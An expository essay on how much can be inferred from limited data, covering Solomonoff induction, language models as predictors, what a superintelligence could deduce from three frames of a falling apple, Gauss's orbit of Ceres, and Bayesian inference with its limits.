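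Processing data cannot increase the information they contain about a hypothesis. Software can make a blurred number plate easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that left no trace in the picture. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) reports a small related experiment, in which a program started with eight digits generated by a hidden rule. In one version, the program added its own predictions to its evidence for 14 rounds, after which it predicted further digits with 54 per cent accuracy, about the same as at the start. When the researchers instead supplied true digits from random positions, accuracy reached 99 per cent. Scientists could still be wasting data, because this limit applies to how much information the data contain, not how much of it people have found.

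Noise sets another limit. If single measurements have independent random errors of typical size σ, the error in the average of n measurements is about

σ / √n

Suppose a bathroom scale has a random error of one kilogram. Averaging 100 weighings reduces the error to about 100 grams, and reducing it to 10 grams takes 10,000 weighings, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data. If the scale also reads two kilograms too heavy every time, averaging more weighings will not reveal that error.

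By the same arithmetic, detecting a small effect takes a lot of data. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time provides, on average, about 0.0003 bits of evidence per toss that it isn't fair. Getting ten bits, enough to multiply the odds that it's biased by about a thousand, takes about 35,000 tosses. A superintelligence that saw only the results would need just as many. It might need fewer tosses if it could also measure the coin's shape, but that would be a new observation.

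Some questions stay open however much data of one kind arrives. Two hypotheses are *not identifiable* from a kind of data if

P(D given H₁) = P(D given H₂) for every possible D.

If two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is always one, and more data of the same kind cannot tell them apart. For example, someone who always buys a coffee and a bun together and sees only the total cannot work out either price, even after a thousand visits, but could work out both after buying one coffee on its own.

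When several rules fit the same data, more data can often decide between them. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule "successive even numbers", but Zenil and colleagues point out that infinitely many other programs print the same four numbers and diverge later. Solomonoff induction would favour the even numbers because a short program prints them. That preference comes from the prior, and only later numbers can test it.

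### Why expect patterns at all?

Solomonoff induction assumes that the world is more likely to follow a short program than a long one. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that if every possible world is instead equally likely, all learning methods do equally well, on average, on cases they have not seen.

Counting proves this. Of the 1,024 twenty-digit binary strings that begin 0101010101, exactly half continue with a 0. If all are equally likely, a learner who expects the pattern to continue will be right about the next digit half the time, and so will one who expects it to break or one who tosses a coin. In such a world, experience gives no information about what comes next.

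Rathmanner and Hutter reply that it is absurd to treat our world as a random draw of this kind. Nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next one is equally likely to be black, white or red. Data compression provides stronger evidence. Any given compression program can shorten fewer than one in a thousand randomly drawn strings by more than ten bits. Yet ordinary software routinely halves the size of a text file, and other programs compress photographs of natural scenery well. This would almost never happen if all strings were equally likely.

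This is a good reply to the theorems, but it does not prove that the patterns will last. David Hume pointed out that expecting the future to resemble the past is itself an inference from the past. Scientists assume this resemblance anyway, and a superintelligence would have to as well.

The reply also leaves open which patterns a learner should expect. Sterkenburg argues that every learner a computer can run must favour some patterns over others, and will therefore do well in some worlds and badly in others. Machine-learning researchers call this built-in preference an *inductive bias*. A reasoner can learn from very few observations if its bias suits the world, but something must have produced that fit. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* treats a good bias as a form of knowledge. Evolution gave people some of their biases through countless generations of trial and error.

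A missing principle could save much data if a good bias is mostly a short general rule, such as a preference for simple equations, because somebody could then discover a better rule and give it to a machine. It could not save much if the bias is mostly accumulated detail about how this particular world works, because that detail has to come from data.

Zenil and colleagues ran another small experiment relevant to this question. They listed 11,250 rules for generating binary digits and picked 48 as targets. They then tested how well several methods could predict the next 64 digits from the first 16 that each target produced.

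| Method | Digits predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Small neural network trained on the 16 digits | 54 per cent |
| Listed rules that fit, weighted by simplicity | 65 per cent |
| Listed rules that fit, weighted equally | 75 per cent |

Having the right list of rules helped a lot, but weighting the rules by simplicity gave worse predictions than weighting them equally. The researchers chose the list and made sure it contained the answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about science in general. It does show that the general principle of favoring simplicity isn't necessarily the valuable part.

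### The price of approximation

*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes a search method by the computer scientist Leonid Levin as an optimal way to approximate Solomonoff induction. Levin's search runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of length. It can find any program that reproduces the data and halts, but each extra bit in that program roughly doubles the search time.

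A computer that tested 10^18 programs a second would get through all the 40-bit programs in about a microsecond. The 100-bit programs would take 40,000 years, and the 1,000-bit programs more than 10^275 years. A text message could therefore contain enough information to single out a theory that no blind search would ever find. Cryptography relies on a similar gap. An encrypted email usually contains enough information to determine what its sender wrote, but recovering the message without the key would take far too long.

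Scientists find long theories by building on earlier ones rather than trying every program in turn. A superintelligence would presumably do the same, only better. Its speed would then depend on its ideas about where to look, which the theory of Solomonoff induction doesn't supply.

Practical methods save computation by considering fewer hypotheses. One family follows the principle of *minimum description length*, which favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Suppose that nine out of ten points lie exactly on a parabola. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* counts five numbers to describe the parabola and list the stray point as an exception. It counts ten for a straight line with its many exceptions, and ten for a complicated curve through all the points, so the principle favours the parabola. Another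 method, context tree weighting, averages over many simple rules in which the next symbol depends on the last few.

Both methods are useful, but neither keeps the guarantee that made the ideal attractive, because Putnam's argument applies to every method that a computer can run.

### Language models as universal predictors

Large language models have revived interest in the theory. They are trained to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, by giving high probability to what people wrote. Better prediction allows better compression, because a token takes fewer bits to record when the model gives it a high probability. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) goes further and presents the models as workable versions of Solomonoff's reasoner.

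Zenil and colleagues disagree. They tested how well 26 versions of openly available models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), could predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a simple method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this counting method a tenth of its weight can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it, for the same reason that Solomonoff's reasoner can never fall far behind the true program. After 24 digits of its worst sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Over longer runs, three of the models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind.

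This is decent evidence against the strong claim, at least for these models. It doesn't show that language models are poor learners. They trained mostly on text, where bare strings of three digits are rare, and the test ignored any probability they gave to other tokens, which was up to 83 per cent for one model. A mixture that gave the counting method less than a tenth of its weight could also trail that method by more than 3.32 bits. The newest commercial systems, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge, can write and test explicit programs, which brings them closer to the kind of search Solomonoff had in mind.

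Sterkenburg raises a more basic objection, that for any predictor a computer can run, someone can choose a programming language and a limit on computing time that make it count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Knowing that a system is such an approximation therefore doesn't help much in judging how well it will learn from few data. It is more useful to ask which patterns the system's predictions rely on, and in which situations those patterns hold.

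Young also points out that Solomonoff's reasoner predicts a single sequence, whereas a language model first trains on a huge collection of separate texts. Young's version of the theory adds this training stage, in which the reasoner spreads its belief over many possible priors and learns from the collection which ones predict well. Its total extra error again has a fixed limit, so its average extra error falls towards zero as the collection grows.

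This is closer to the position of an AI system that has read the scientific literature and then encounters a new disease. It doesn't have to learn chemistry again, so the relevant K is the length of whatever the literature leaves out about the disease. That could be short for a new strain of a familiar virus and very long for a disease that works in a way nobody has seen before. Because K is uncomputable, the system has no general method for working out in advance which case it is in.

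## What could be learned from three frames of a falling apple?

Even a poor video contains more bits than it takes to write down the laws of physics, but most of those bits have nothing to do with the laws. The falling apple in *That Alien Message* is a good test case because the numbers are easy to work out. Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but "under direct consideration". He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

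"Under consideration" could mean three things. The superintelligence might only have written the theory down, along with many others. It might give the theory a substantial probability. Or it might know the theory well enough to use it, for example to calculate how much faster a clock runs on a mountain than at sea level.

If Yudkowsky means only that the superintelligence would write down general relativity, he is right, but it wouldn't need the video of the apple to do so. A program that prints every possible equation will eventually print Einstein's, and an ideal Solomonoff reasoner considers every computable theory before it sees a single frame. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a criticism of Yudkowsky's passage, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal remarks that a monkey with a typewriter could write down Newton's equations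 without having deduced them.

### One number from three pictures

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers 2 millimetres of the scene, so an apple 8 centimetres wide is 40 pixels across. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be how far the apple has fallen in each frame. The distance it moves between two frames depends partly on the speed it already had. Subtracting the first movement from the second removes that speed and leaves only the acceleration, g:

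(y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁) = g × (time between frames)²

On Earth this comes to about 11 millimetres, or five and a half pixels. If software locates the apple to the nearest pixel, each position has a typical error of about 0.3 pixels, and the three errors combine to about 0.7 pixels. The superintelligence would therefore know g to within about 13 per cent. Motion blur could raise the error to 20 per cent, while fitting the apple's whole outline could bring it well below 10.

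It would also need to know the frame rate and the scale. Without them, it would learn only that the apple moves 0.14 apple widths further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. An apple falling on the Moon, filmed at twelve frames a second, would look the same.

Three frames can't show whether the apple's acceleration is constant, because any three positions exactly fit a constant acceleration with some starting position and speed. Checking would require at least a fourth frame.

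More frames help a lot at first. A camera that films the whole of a one-metre drop takes about 14 frames, which reduce the error in g to about 0.2 per cent. By the end of the drop, air resistance is about 2 per cent of the apple's weight, so a careful reasoner might begin to notice it. Readers of the story suggested that a video of a falling rock could also reveal other things, such as what the rock and the light source are made of. Another reader objected that a webcam records only three numbers for the colour of each pixel, which discards nearly all of the spectrum a chemist would use.

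Three uncompressed high-definition frames contain about 150 million bits. Yet if every difference between 0 and 100 pixels seemed equally likely beforehand, measuring it this precisely provides only about five bits about the apple's acceleration. The other bits mostly record the apple's skin, the lighting, the background and camera noise. The file's size is therefore a poor guide to how much physics anyone could learn from it, which titotal illustrates with a 400-megapixel camera that is little better than a toy one in a dark room with the lens cap on.

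### Einstein and Newton predict the same video

At the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions for a falling object by about one part in a billion. Over 11 millimetres, that is a hundredth of a nanometre, or roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. A slightly heavier Earth would have the same effect, so even a perfect camera couldn't distinguish the two theories from these frames. Even if the superintelligence knew the Earth's mass exactly and the camera's errors averaged out perfectly, it would need to film ten sets of three frames every second for hundreds of millions of years to collect ten bits of evidence for Einstein over Newton.

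The likelihood ratio between the two theories is therefore effectively one. If the superintelligence favours either theory after three frames, the preference comes from its prior.

Astronomers found the evidence that distinguishes Einstein's theory from Newton's where gravity is stronger or the measurements cover far more time. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). titotal gives 38, the first estimate, from 1859. Einstein's theory also predicts that the Sun bends light grazing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers tested by photographing stars during the solar eclipse of 1919.

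### Would the video even reveal Newton's law?

Under Newton's law of gravitation, every mass attracts every other, but titotal argues that a video of apples would count against this. Two apples dropped side by side accelerate downwards together and do not visibly approach each other.

Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons, which accelerates each of them by about 2.7 × 10^-11 metres per second squared. That is more than ten times the acceleration in titotal's post, which apparently doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass. The motion is still far too small to see, because in ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres, less than a millionth of a pixel. Alone in empty space, the apples would take about 30 hours to collide, whereas titotal gives five days. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard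 as the other apple's gravity does. Averaging over many videos would not necessarily remove the effect of the air, because air flowing around two apples might also nudge them together.

Newton's law of gravity predicts exactly what the video shows if its constant is small enough, so calling the video evidence against Newton goes too far. The video rules out only the versions of the law in which small objects attract each other strongly. But the remaining versions require something out of view to pull the apples down, and it has to be about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in the picture.

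Other explanations fit the apple's three positions equally well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The ground might pull equally on everything, whatever its mass. Objects might have a hidden property, similar to electric charge, that pulls them down, or they might naturally speed up unless something stops them. More frames of the same drop would not distinguish between these explanations.

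Einstein used the idea behind the spaceship example on his way to general relativity. Nobody inside a small closed room can tell steady acceleration from gravity. A superintelligence that noticed this would have a useful hint about which theory to invent, but no evidence that the theory was true.

Under Newton's law, gravity also weakens with the square of the distance. This is a natural guess in three dimensions, since an influence that spreads out evenly thins at that rate. Checking it is much harder, because the Earth's pull grows by only about three parts in ten million during a one-metre fall. That shifts the apple by some 50 nanometres, or 1/40,000 of a pixel.

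The blade of grass poses a similar problem. Its curve depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, so a blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff would bend into the same shape. Nobody could use a single picture to work out the weight or the stiffness separately.

People got round such problems by building equipment. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish hung a rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire, brought lead balls of about 160 kilograms close to them, and measured how far the rod turned. He enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody could do this experiment by accident, and that no ordinary webcam would happen to record it. A reader of *That Alien Message* made the related point that one has to compare a dropped rock with one that nobody dropped.

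### Could thought alone favour Einstein?

If the frames cannot distinguish between the theories, Yudkowsky's claim depends on how probable general relativity would seem to a very good reasoner before it had seen much data. Some commenters on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* defend him on this point.

One commenter notes that the inverse-square law follows exactly from Newton's theory and approximately from Einstein's, so observing it would favour neither. Newton's theory feels like the default because people learn it first. A mind that had studied the geometry of curved spaces for the equivalent of many lifetimes might find Einstein's just as simple. titotal replies that Newton's theory takes far fewer symbols and much less computing, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use a constant downward pull instead of either theory. The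 commenter answers that a law can be simple and still be hard to compute with. For example, physicists admire the theory of the strong nuclear force for its elegance, but its equations are hard to solve even with computers.

The commenter is right about computing, but whether Einstein's equation is simple remains an open question. It fits on one line only because its symbols stand for long definitions of curvature. How much length those definitions add depends on the reasoner's programming language, and three frames of an apple can't determine which language to use.

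Another commenter offers a more ambitious defence, based on the apple's existence. They argue that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples, because stable matter and chemistry depend on other physics, including quantum theory. A superintelligence could work out which simple laws allow apples to exist and discard the rest. Once it had a quantum field theory, general relativity would be a fairly short step, because the simplest way to add gravity to such a theory gives Einstein's results wherever gravity is weak.

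This is the best argument for giving the theory a substantial probability, and it uses information in the picture beyond the measurement of g. But an apple's existence is much better evidence for quantum theory than for curved space and time. The argument also requires the superintelligence to calculate, from the basic laws alone, whether a world would grow fruit, which might take more computation than any physical machine could do.

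titotal has another answer, which is that neither of the pictures in his post is real. Both the apple and the grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains no theory of gravity, so nobody could deduce one from them. A commenter objects that a program able to draw such an apple is probably longer than the laws of physics, which makes it the less likely explanation. That is a fair reply for a mind that starts with no information about where its pictures come from. Still, the superintelligence would have to leave some probability for the graphics, and for every other process that could produce the same pixels.

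So the superintelligence might reasonably take general relativity seriously, mostly because of mathematics it could have done before the video began. But it could not use the theory. For example, to calculate how much faster a clock runs on a mountain, it would need the speed of light, which it could not measure from the apple's fall.

### How Gauss found Ceres

Astronomers once got a remarkable result from three observations. Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres, the first known asteroid, from Palermo on 1 January 1801. He followed it until 11 February, and soon afterwards the Sun's glare hid it. Foderà Serio, Manara and Sicoli, in *Giuseppe Piazzi and the Discovery of Ceres*, count 21 observations covering only three degrees of sky. Johann Karl Burckhardt in Paris calculated an orbit, but nobody could find Ceres where he predicted. By August several astronomers had begun to think it did not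 exist, according to MacTutor's *The Missing Planet*.

Carl Friedrich Gauss, a 24-year-old mathematician, took up the problem that autumn. ThatsMaths' *Gauss Predicts the Orbit of Ceres* (2021) explains why three observations can be enough. Six numbers describe an orbit around the Sun. Two give the tilt of its plane, three give the ellipse's size, shape and orientation, and one gives the planet's position at a chosen time. A telescope shows a planet's direction but not its distance, so each observation provides two angles, and three observations provide six.

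According to Weiss's *Gauss and Ceres* (1999), Gauss began with the observations of 1 January, 21 January and 11 February and spent more than 100 hours calculating. He estimated Ceres's distance on the middle date, used it to work out the other two distances and a rough orbit, then used the orbit to improve the estimate. He repeated this until the distances and the orbit agreed. In a summary of his early methods, Gauss describes a further step, adjusting the orbit to fit all the other observations as closely as possible.

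According to the historian Merz (1906), the orbit Gauss calculated put Ceres six or seven degrees east of where Burckhardt, Piazzi and the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers expected it, a gap of more than a dozen widths of the full Moon. Franz Xaver von Zach pointed his telescope there on 7 December, saw Ceres, and confirmed the sighting on 31 December.

This is good evidence for the claim that scientists waste data. The other astronomers had the same observations and knew the same law of gravity, and lacked only better mathematics. Gauss, in *Theory of the Motion of the Heavenly Bodies Moving about the Sun* (1809), recalls that everyone had thought it impossible to determine an orbit completely from such a short run of observations.

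But Gauss needed so few observations only because Newton's law had already narrowed the possible paths to those that six numbers can describe. That law relied on decades of measurements by Tycho Brahe and others. Someone without the law could have drawn any number of smooth curves through Piazzi's three positions, with no way to tell which led to Ceres eleven months later.

The stronger assumption that the orbit is a circle would have required even less data. A circle has no shape or orientation to work out, so four numbers describe the orbit and two observations are enough. Gauss notes that astronomers had used this shortcut for Uranus, and that it worked well because the orbit of Uranus happens to be nearly circular. Ceres has a more elongated orbit, so assuming a circle can misplace it by several degrees.

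Johann Bode in Berlin assumed even more. Foderà Serio and colleagues describe how he used a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets to get Ceres's distance from the Sun, and found a circular orbit that agreed with Piazzi's early positions. The pattern was accurate to within about 1 per cent for Ceres, but it was wrong by nearly 30 per cent for Neptune, which astronomers discovered in 1846.

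### The same frames for a viewer who knows more

Prior knowledge changes what the apple video is good for in the same way.

| What the viewer already knows | What three frames add |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the camera or the scene | The apple moves 0.14 of its width further in each frame |
| The frame rate and the scale | The value of g, to about 13 per cent |
| The frame rate and g | The scale, and so the size of the apple |
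| The frame rate, the scale, Newton's law with its constant, and the Earth's radius | The mass of the Earth, to about 13 per cent |

Someone with the knowledge in the last row can estimate the Earth's mass from less than a tenth of a second of webcam video. The frames are the same in every row, so the difference in what can be inferred comes from Cavendish's experiment with lead balls, surveyors' measurements of the Earth and two centuries of astronomy.

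An AI system that has read the scientific literature starts from the last row, and titotal accepts that no real system would have as little information as the one in the thought experiment. A real system's existing knowledge will save it a great deal of data when a new problem follows known laws, as the orbit of Ceres did. Mercury's orbit did not quite follow Newton's law, but astronomers who trusted the law explained the extra 43 arcseconds by supposing that another planet circled even closer to the Sun, and they spent decades looking for it.

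## Is Bayesian inference the missing principle?

What anyone can learn from three frames of an apple or three sightings of Ceres depends on what they already believe. *Bayesian inference* is the general method for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence, and the mechanic with the broken machine used a simple form of it. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. Yudkowsky thinks that people who reasoned this way could reach correct conclusions much sooner than academic science does.

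### Probability as an extension of logic

For much of the twentieth century, most statisticians treated a probability as the share of repeated trials in which something happens, such as a die landing on six. On that view, general relativity cannot have a probability of being true. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox gave a reason to apply probability to beliefs as well.

*Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003) explains Cox's requirements for any system that grades how plausible statements are. They include that each statement gets a single number, that logically equivalent statements get the same number, and that a statement and its opposite never both become more plausible. Cox proved that any system meeting all the requirements follows the rules of probability theory, though its numbers may be on a different scale. Van Horn (2017) reached the same result from four simpler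 requirements, each of which preserves some feature of ordinary logic.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, imagines building a robot that reasons this way. The robot must use all the relevant evidence it has, and it must reach the same answer by every valid route. Bayes's rule follows from the second demand. The robot can work out the probability that a hypothesis H and some evidence E are both true by starting from either one:

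P(H) × P(E given H) = P(E) × P(H given E)

Dividing both sides by P(E) gives the rule:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

In Jaynes's opening example, a policeman hears an alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewels. Logic alone can't prove that the man is a thief, because he might be the owner, on his way home from a costume party without his key. But if one in a thousand people out at that hour is a burglar, and the scene is a million times as likely with a burglar as with an innocent man, the probability that he is a burglar rises from 0.1% to about 99.9%. Jaynes adds that if policemen saw such things every night and the man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon learn to ignore them.

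Cox's theorem is a strong argument against any rival set of rules that also uses one number per statement, but a weaker one against people who reject the single number. Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, for example, uses separate numbers for how far someone believes a statement and how far they doubt it, so a person who knows nothing can score low on both. Van Horn's practical answer is that one number is simpler and makes decisions easier. The theorem also covers only how the numbers must fit together, so somebody still has to give the robot its hypotheses and starting probabilities.

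### Finding a hypothesis takes more evidence than confirming it

Yudkowsky complains in *Faster Than Science* that the scientific method does not specify which ideas are worth testing, although most of the evidence is needed for that choice. In his example of 4.3 billion equally probable equations, the correct one starts with odds of 1 to 4.3 billion. Raising its probability to 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, means multiplying the odds by about 477 million, which takes 28.8 bits of evidence. Going from 10 to 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, multiplies them by only 81 and takes another 6.3 bits.

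| Probability of the correct equation | Odds | Total bits of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 to 4.3 billion | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 1 to 9 | 28.8 |
| 50 per cent | 1 to 1 | 32.0 |
| 90 per cent | 9 to 1 | 35.2 |

A scientist who can justify giving one equation a one-in-ten chance of being right already has about four-fifths of the evidence needed to be 90 per cent sure of it.

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky uses this reasoning to defend a famous remark. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse photographs contradicted general relativity, and he replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must have had enough evidence to pick his equations out of a vast number of alternatives. It would be an odd coincidence if he had only just enough, so he probably had far more and had good reason to be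 sure.

Einstein's record makes this less convincing. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a version of the theory with the wrong equations. Einstein defended it for about two years, so his feeling that he had found the answer was a poor guide to whether it was correct.

The argument also leaves out what a group can do. Suppose that existing data provide 22 bits, which leaves about a thousand of the 4.3 billion equations. If a thousand laboratories each test a different one, one of them will find the right equation, although none had reason to give its own candidate more than a 0.1 per cent chance. Drug companies work much like this when they screen hundreds of thousands of compounds against a single target. Scientists also take some care in choosing hypotheses. A reader of *Faster Than Science* pointed out that nobody would fund hypotheses drawn from a Ouija board,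 because funders and colleagues already judge which ideas are plausible enough to test.

Still, the arithmetic shows how better inference could replace experiments. Each extra bit a reasoner extracts from old records halves the number of candidates left to test, so ten more bits would reduce a thousand experiments to about one. The calculation doesn't provide a method for extracting those bits.

### Borrowing from related cases

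Bayesian methods do save data in practice when something is already known about similar cases. Suppose a drug lowers adults' blood pressure by 8 points on average, and doctors expect its effect in children to be within about 2 points of that. This expectation is an *informative prior*. A trial in 25 children finds an average fall of 12 points, with a typical error of 2. Bayes's rule weights each source by one over the square of its uncertainty. Here the uncertainties are equal, so the combined estimate is midway between the two, at 10 points, with a typical error of 1.4. Without the adult data, the trial would need 50 children to be as precise.

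The saving depends on the prior being about right. If the drug really lowers children's blood pressure by only 4 points, the adult data pull the estimate towards 8, and the estimate's typical error is 2.2 points. The doctors would have done slightly better with the data from the 25 children alone. In this example, using the adult data helps only if the drug's true effects in adults and children differ by less than about 3.5 points.

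A *hierarchical prior* lets the data determine how much to borrow. Suppose a company tests a drug in many regions. The average effect is 8, and chance gives each region's result a typical error of 3. If the results are scattered by about 3, chance explains all of it and the drug probably works equally well everywhere. Wider scatter indicates real differences. The table gives the estimate for a region that measured an effect of 18.

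| Scatter of the regions' results | Implied real differences | Weight on the region's own result | Estimate for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 per cent | 8 |
| 3.6 | 2 | 31 per cent | 11 |
| 5.0 | 4 | 64 per cent | 14 |
| 9.5 | 9 | 90 per cent | 17 |

Researchers used a model of this kind to compare regions in a large trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, according to draft guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, titled *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The guidance also describes the final trial of Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. Its main analysis formally included data from an earlier, smaller trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

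Sahil Khanna and colleagues (2022) reported a final trial in which 267 patients received Rebyota or a placebo. Their model, which borrowed data from an earlier trial, estimated success rates of 70.6 per cent for Rebyota and 57.5 per cent for the placebo, and a 99.1 per cent probability that Rebyota was better. A conventional trial with two equal groups would need roughly 410 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Borrowing therefore made a smaller final trial workable, but the borrowed data came from patients whom doctors had already treated in the earlier trial.

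Political scientists have made larger savings in data. A national survey may include only a few people from a small American state, so researchers used to pool many surveys to measure opinion there. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2009) found that a hierarchical model could estimate opinion in each state accurately from a single large national survey. People of similar age, education and race tend to answer alike wherever they live, so the model can use the answers of the many similar people surveyed in other states.

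### Where do the starting probabilities come from?

The adult trials provided a prior for the children, but a new question may have no such precedent. If we then treat every possibility as equally likely, the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. Shafer's example, which Van Horn discusses, is whether there is life around the star Sirius. If the list is "life" and "no life", life gets a probability of one half. If the list is "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", life gets one third.

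Van Horn replies that the two lists express different knowledge, because whoever wrote the longer one knew that life needs planets. That is fair, but a scientist can't use it to decide which list to write for a question that nobody understands yet. Jaynes hoped to derive a unique prior from exactly what a person does and does not know, but his method sometimes permits several priors and sometimes none, as Van Horn acknowledges.

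A common defence is that enough data will bring people with different priors into agreement. Suppose one scientist gives a theory a prior of 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000. After ten bits of evidence in its favour, the first is 99 per cent sure and the second only 51 per cent. After 20 bits, both are at least 99.9 per cent sure. This defence works for fields with plenty of data, but a superintelligence that is supposed to need very little could still reach conclusions that depend heavily on its prior.

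Gelman and Shalizi (2010) give a more useful reply in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. Both are statisticians, and Gelman co-wrote a leading textbook on Bayesian methods. They treat a prior as one more assumption in a model, and don't require it to express anyone's real beliefs. A researcher can work out what the whole model predicts, compare that with the data, and change the prior if they don't match.

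### When the right answer is not on the list

Bayes's rule redistributes belief among the hypotheses a reasoner already has. Gelman and Shalizi say that in social science they have never seen a list that contained the exact truth, or came close. They describe what happens then. Let d be the number of bits per observation, on average, by which a hypothesis predicts worse than the true process would. After n observations, the probability of each hypothesis is roughly proportional to

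prior × 2^(−n × d)

Probability therefore concentrates on whichever hypothesis has the smallest d, even if that hypothesis is a bad one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only the possibilities that it lands heads 30 per cent of the time or 60 per cent of the time. The first has a d of about 0.126 and the second about 0.029. If both start out equally probable, the odds in favour of 60 per cent will typically be about 800 to 1 after 100 tosses. After a thousand tosses, the reasoner will be almost certain, wrongly, that the coin favours heads.

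If a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent, both are equally wrong and the reasoner never settles on either. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds about 4 × 10^17 to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis. Later tosses can make the reasoner just as sure of the other.

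Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is to check the model against the data, which doesn't require a rival model. The researcher uses the fitted model to simulate new data and looks for ways the real data differ. For the coin, the 60 per cent model would produce about 600 heads in a thousand tosses, give or take 15. The real coin produces about 500, so the model is clearly wrong.

They used the same approach in a study of American voting. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs showed that this assumption didn't fit the data. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that the voting gap between rich and poor was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Bayesian methods let them estimate the effect in states with few respondents, but they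 learned from the graphs that they needed a new model.

Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because it is not a definite hypothesis and nobody can calculate how probable it makes the data. Gelman and Shalizi note that different values for this probability would change the results substantially. Solomonoff induction avoids the problem by listing every computable hypothesis, which no real machine can do. A real reasoner must sometimes notice that all its hypotheses are bad and think of a new one. Physicists did this around 1900, when they could see that Newton's physics had serious problems before they had anything to replace it.

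### Too many combinations

Even a reasoner with the right hypotheses and sensible priors may be unable to do the calculation. Statisticians often describe a problem as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to those that directly affect it. A hundred yes-or-no quantities have about 10^30 possible combinations, and each additional quantity doubles that number.

Clever methods avoid most of the combinations in many networks, but probably not in all. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is *NP-hard*. A method that was fast for every network could therefore solve thousands of other difficult problems quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), which surveys these results, adds that approximation does not avoid the difficulty in general, because Paul Dagum and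 Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard too. If the work doubles with each added quantity, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more quantities.

These results describe the worst case. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999), Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan compare the problem to engineering, where the exact equations for a bridge or an aircraft wing are often impossible to solve but approximate methods work well. Their example was a medical diagnosis network that linked about 600 diseases to about 4,000 symptoms and test results. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes another option, which is to draw random samples from the posterior. This is sometimes feasible when calculating the probabilities is not. Gelman and Shalizi credit the spread of Bayesian statistics to practical methods of this kind.

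It is often hard to predict which problems will be easy. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) presents a method that is fast for a well-defined class of problems, but a user can't tell beforehand how much work a particular problem will take. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations than people have, though nobody knows how much they would help with an unfamiliar scientific problem.

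### Evidence that everybody already knew

Astronomers had known about the unexplained 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed in November 1915 that his new theory accounted for them. Physicists counted this as strong support. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that a Bayesian cannot. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), quotes his argument. If scientists already know the evidence E, then P(E) is 1. P(E given H) is also 1, and Bayes's rule becomes

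P(H given E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

In Bayesian inference, updating on old evidence, which is already known and so has probability 1, doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis. This matters for the hope that a superintelligence could make discoveries from existing records, because everything in those records is old evidence.

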